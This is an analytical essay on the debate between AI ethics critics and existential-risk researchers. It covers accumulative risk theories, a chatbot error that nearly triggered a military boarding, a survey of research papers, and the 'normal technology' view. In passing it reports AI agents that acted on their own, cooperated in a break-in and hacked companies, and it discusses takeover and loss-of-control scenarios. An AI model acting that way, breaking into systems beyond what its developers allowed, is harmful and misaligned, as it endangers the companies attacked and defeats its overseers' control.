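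Other objections have held up poorly. Bender's phrase "random actions" doesn't describe the agents that worked together on a break-in two months later. Maréchal's point about responsibility holds up better, although a bomb, unlike these agents, doesn't act on its own. When a dog gets out and bites a neighbour, the owner is responsible even though they didn't intend it. Similarly, people can hold OpenAI responsible for the July incident and also worry that its agents surprised it.

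David Futrelle took the opposite side in *The Nation* in September. He compared the summer's reports of agents hacking companies to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one probably has an infestation. Futrelle grants that agents "can't actually feel excitement" but notes that they can act as though they do. He therefore accepts what many critics say about the inner life of machines, but he is still afraid. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the July incident, who said it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though this figure is her impression rather than a measurement. The cockroach comparison also has a weakness, because companies that hear of one break-in search their own records, and more searching produces more reports.

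Ten days later Branko Marcetic called the extinction debate largely beside the point, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). His position is milder than Seymour's, which Jacobin also published. Marcetic thinks people should find out what happened in July and worry about a future superintelligence. But he says that AI already endangers everyone because it is "flawed, error-ridden technology" that governments and companies push into every part of life. This argument depends partly on AI being weak. Yet people check a tool less as it becomes more reliable, so a rare mistake by a reliable system may do more damage than a common mistake by an unreliable one.

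Some writers outside these magazines accuse the left of denial. The Dutch historian Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, says liberals and academics are treating AI the way the right treated climate change, moving from one excuse to the next. The comparison fits critics who keep finding new things that AI supposedly can't do, but it is weaker on evidence, because climate scientists had measured a trend and overwhelmingly agreed on its cause, while AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, who thinks the left has "completely abdicated" its part in discussing humanity's long-term future. Achiam has an interest in defending his employer, and Sanders is a conspicuous exception to the claim.

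Maréchal fears that progressives will ally themselves with effective altruists because both oppose the technology industry's right wing. She calls this the fallacy that the enemy of my enemy is my friend, and notes how much money effective altruists are putting into congressional primaries and fellowships. Such an alliance isn't necessarily a mistake, since two groups can support the same audit law for different reasons, but those differences become a problem when someone has to decide what the auditors will look for.

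### From a chatbot's mistake to a nuclear war

Several writers have tried to connect the two sides' concerns by showing how an ordinary harm could lead to a catastrophe. Marcetic gives an unusually concrete case, which CNN had reported. Only the first three steps below happened, all in the spring of 2026.

1. An analyst at an American special operations command used a chatbot to write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
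2. Officials believed the report. The military prepared to intercept and board the ship, and planes took off.
3. Officials looked into the report, found the mistake and called off the operation.
4. If they had not, an armed party would have boarded the ship, and somebody might have started shooting.
5. China might have retaliated, and the fighting might have grown into a war.
6. One side might have used nuclear weapons, which Marcetic considers quite likely in a war between the two countries.
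7. Smoke from burning cities could have blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe this "nuclear winter" as a possible route to famine and even extinction.

Marcetic reports that younger analysts tended to trust AI too much and that the Pentagon was adopting it in a hurry. Neither problem requires a machine with goals of its own, and the remedies are ordinary, such as requiring a second person to check the sources.

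One such mistake is unlikely to end in a nuclear war. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three uncertain steps has a one-in-ten chance: that a boarding leads to fighting, that the fighting becomes a war, and that the war turns nuclear. The chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if armed forces using AI made a hundred such mistakes in a year and caught none of them, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be

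1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

Long chains of causes deserve attention even though any one chain will probably break. Loi and colleagues, writing for AlgorithmWatch, suspect that longtermists neglect them. Their example runs from human rights violations to weaker democracy, then to governments that can't cooperate, and finally to a world that can't deal with an existential threat. They call this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. They admit that the suspected neglect still needs empirical research. Their comparison with misaligned AI also needs it.

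The calculation doesn't account for people learning from near misses. Officials who have almost started a war over a chatbot's mistake will probably check the next report more carefully, so there would be fewer than a hundred mistakes.

### Harms that build up

Kasirzadeh turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory. Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", and most stories of AI doom have one, such as the moment a superintelligence takes over. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis. Her accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

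She takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A failure in one part spreads to the parts connected to it, as when one power station goes down and overloads its neighbours. Some effects feed back and grow. Past a threshold, a small disturbance can then abruptly change the whole system.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, markets collapse and riots break out. People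 no longer believe anything their governments say, so nobody can organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but most economies recovered from it. Her hypothesis requires a permanent collapse, and the claim of permanence is the least supported part of her argument.

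Social harms can also be hard to notice while they accumulate. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that people can easily picture a single catastrophic event, whereas the effects of millions of daily conversations with AI may build up without any one conversation breaking a rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how capable AI spreads because it is useful, replaces human workers, and eventually leaves many of them unable to pay for basic needs. Regulators would struggle to stop this at the start because hardly anyone objects to a useful machine, so they would have to protect people's incomes later.

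Before ChatGPT existed, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made a more modest claim, that AI could be what Ord calls a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. Misinformation spread by recommendation software, for instance, could persuade people to refuse vaccines during a pandemic much deadlier than Covid-19. An arms race over AI could increase the chance of nuclear war and also tempt developers to neglect safety. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't assume that AI will become more powerful, so somebody who is certain that progress will stop tomorrow can still accept their reasons for concern about extinction. The Southaven turbines likewise give critics of that concern an argument that doesn't depend on further progress.

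Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios such as Kasirzadeh's leave out resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he observes that feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or their privacy tend to notice, and they strike, sue, protest and vote. The campaigns against data centres are an example. Jedlička still expects serious conflict, and suggests that the expectation of superintelligence could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any such machine exists. Resistance could therefore stop the move towards collapse or add another shock.

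### Shared problems

Even researchers who accept that present harms and catastrophes are connected seldom work on both. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety researchers. They used a language model to score nearly all of the papers on how seriously each engaged with the other field and how far it combined both fields' concerns.

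| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Doesn't seriously engage with it | 95.4% of the total |
| Places the two sets of concerns side by side | 72 |
| Engages with it and combines the two | 59 |
| Engages with it in order to reject it | 32 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's view outright (1.48% versus 0.34%). An engineer improving a method for detecting bias has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence, so the 95.4% figure is less damning than it sounds.

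The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and their initial agreement with the model, corrected for chance, was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final figures overstate their independent agreement with the model.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want AI ethics and AI safety researchers to work on problems they already share, without having to agree on a philosophy. Researchers in both fields complain, for instance, that tests of AI systems often don't measure what they are supposed to. An ethics researcher may find that a test of fairness never defines fairness, and a safety researcher may find that a lie detector for models responds to the word "not" rather than to falsehood. Better standards for tests would help both. Another shared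 problem is the behavior of many AI systems together, since systems that are safe individually may fail in the same way at once. Only six of the papers that dealt with both fields discussed it.

The 59 papers that combine the two fields mostly discuss values, such as whose preferences a model should follow. None of them studies how to make models robust against attacks and unusual conditions, compared with about 20% of the papers that ignore the other field. Researchers have so far combined the fields mostly in discussions of principle, where doing so is easiest, and much less in engineering.

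### Rights and institutions

Loi and colleagues doubt that the two sides can cooperate as equals while one of them calculates expected value across all future generations. They conclude that the perspectives aren't incompatible in themselves, but that "one framework is designed to override the other". Their alternative starts from rights, which in their view nobody may violate just because others would benefit. They would assess how an AI system affects fundamental rights, involve the people it affects, and build institutions that can also handle later developments. However, someone can fear extinction without relying on calculations about future generations, and the right to life is also a fundamental right.

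Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also start from institutions, but expect much more from the technology. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species. Readers often took "normal" to mean weak, a misreading that Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) corrected in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They added that anyone who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. They had argued that people and organisations change slowly, however good the models are.

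In November 2026 the three researchers drew this as a chart of how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies take AI's power very seriously but give the obstacles little weight. According to Kapoor and colleagues, some of the industry's fiercest critics do the same, and see slowing AI progress as the main way to keep people safe. Others take the obstacles seriously but not AI's power, and defend existing professions and procedures as though nothing should change.

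Kapoor and colleagues want people to take both sides seriously. In medicine, one side predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and the other replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials are slow and ask how to make them faster. They treat dangers the same way. They expect powerful models to be widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding accidents and attacks, and they consider alignment only one defence among several.

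Some critics reject even the description of AI as "normal". Watters (2026) treats the word as a rhetorical choice in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education. The objection has some force, because a teacher who hears that a technology is normal may feel less free to refuse it. It would also apply however capable AI became.

### Objections from both sides

The critics' main objection to joining the two concerns is that harms are still judged by their bearing on extinction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen begin with the familiar argument that even a tiny reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. Kasirzadeh says in a footnote that not all social harms have existential implications, and that her scenario includes only those that could affect whole systems. Marcetic describes a case in which American officers reportedly trusted an AI tool to catch errors in their targeting,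 and a strike killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Those deaths matter whether or not they make a wider collapse more likely. If a government funded work on present harms only because they might lead to catastrophe, it would have little reason to pay for a wrongly arrested man's lawyer.

Kasirzadeh could answer that a harm can matter both in itself and for what it might cause. Her theory allows this, and the possible consequences would give officials who care little about one man's arrest a reason to look at the software behind it. The critics worry about budgets, because an agency created to prevent collapse will rank harms by their contribution to collapse unless the law that sets it up says otherwise.

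People who fear a sudden loss of control object that better public debate, fairer courts and stronger unions would help against the slow decline Kasirzadeh describes, but would not make a superintelligence do what its developers intended. She agrees and recommends two kinds of oversight, though a government with money for only one would still have to choose between them. For sudden catastrophes, she wants international monitoring of the most advanced AI development, as with nuclear weapons. For accumulating harms, she wants separate bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

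The complaint also applies to Kapoor and colleagues. An attacker needs nobody's approval, so slow institutions don't delay an attack the way they delay a new medicine, which a regulator must approve and doctors must learn to use. If AI became much more capable within months, the defences they recommend might still be years away. Their best answer is that many of those defences work against several dangers. A hospital with its own generator copes better with a blackout whether a criminal, a foreign army or a runaway AI agent caused it. But a generator would be little help against a system that could outplan everyone trying to stop it, and people who think such a system is likely will still want engineers working on how to control it.
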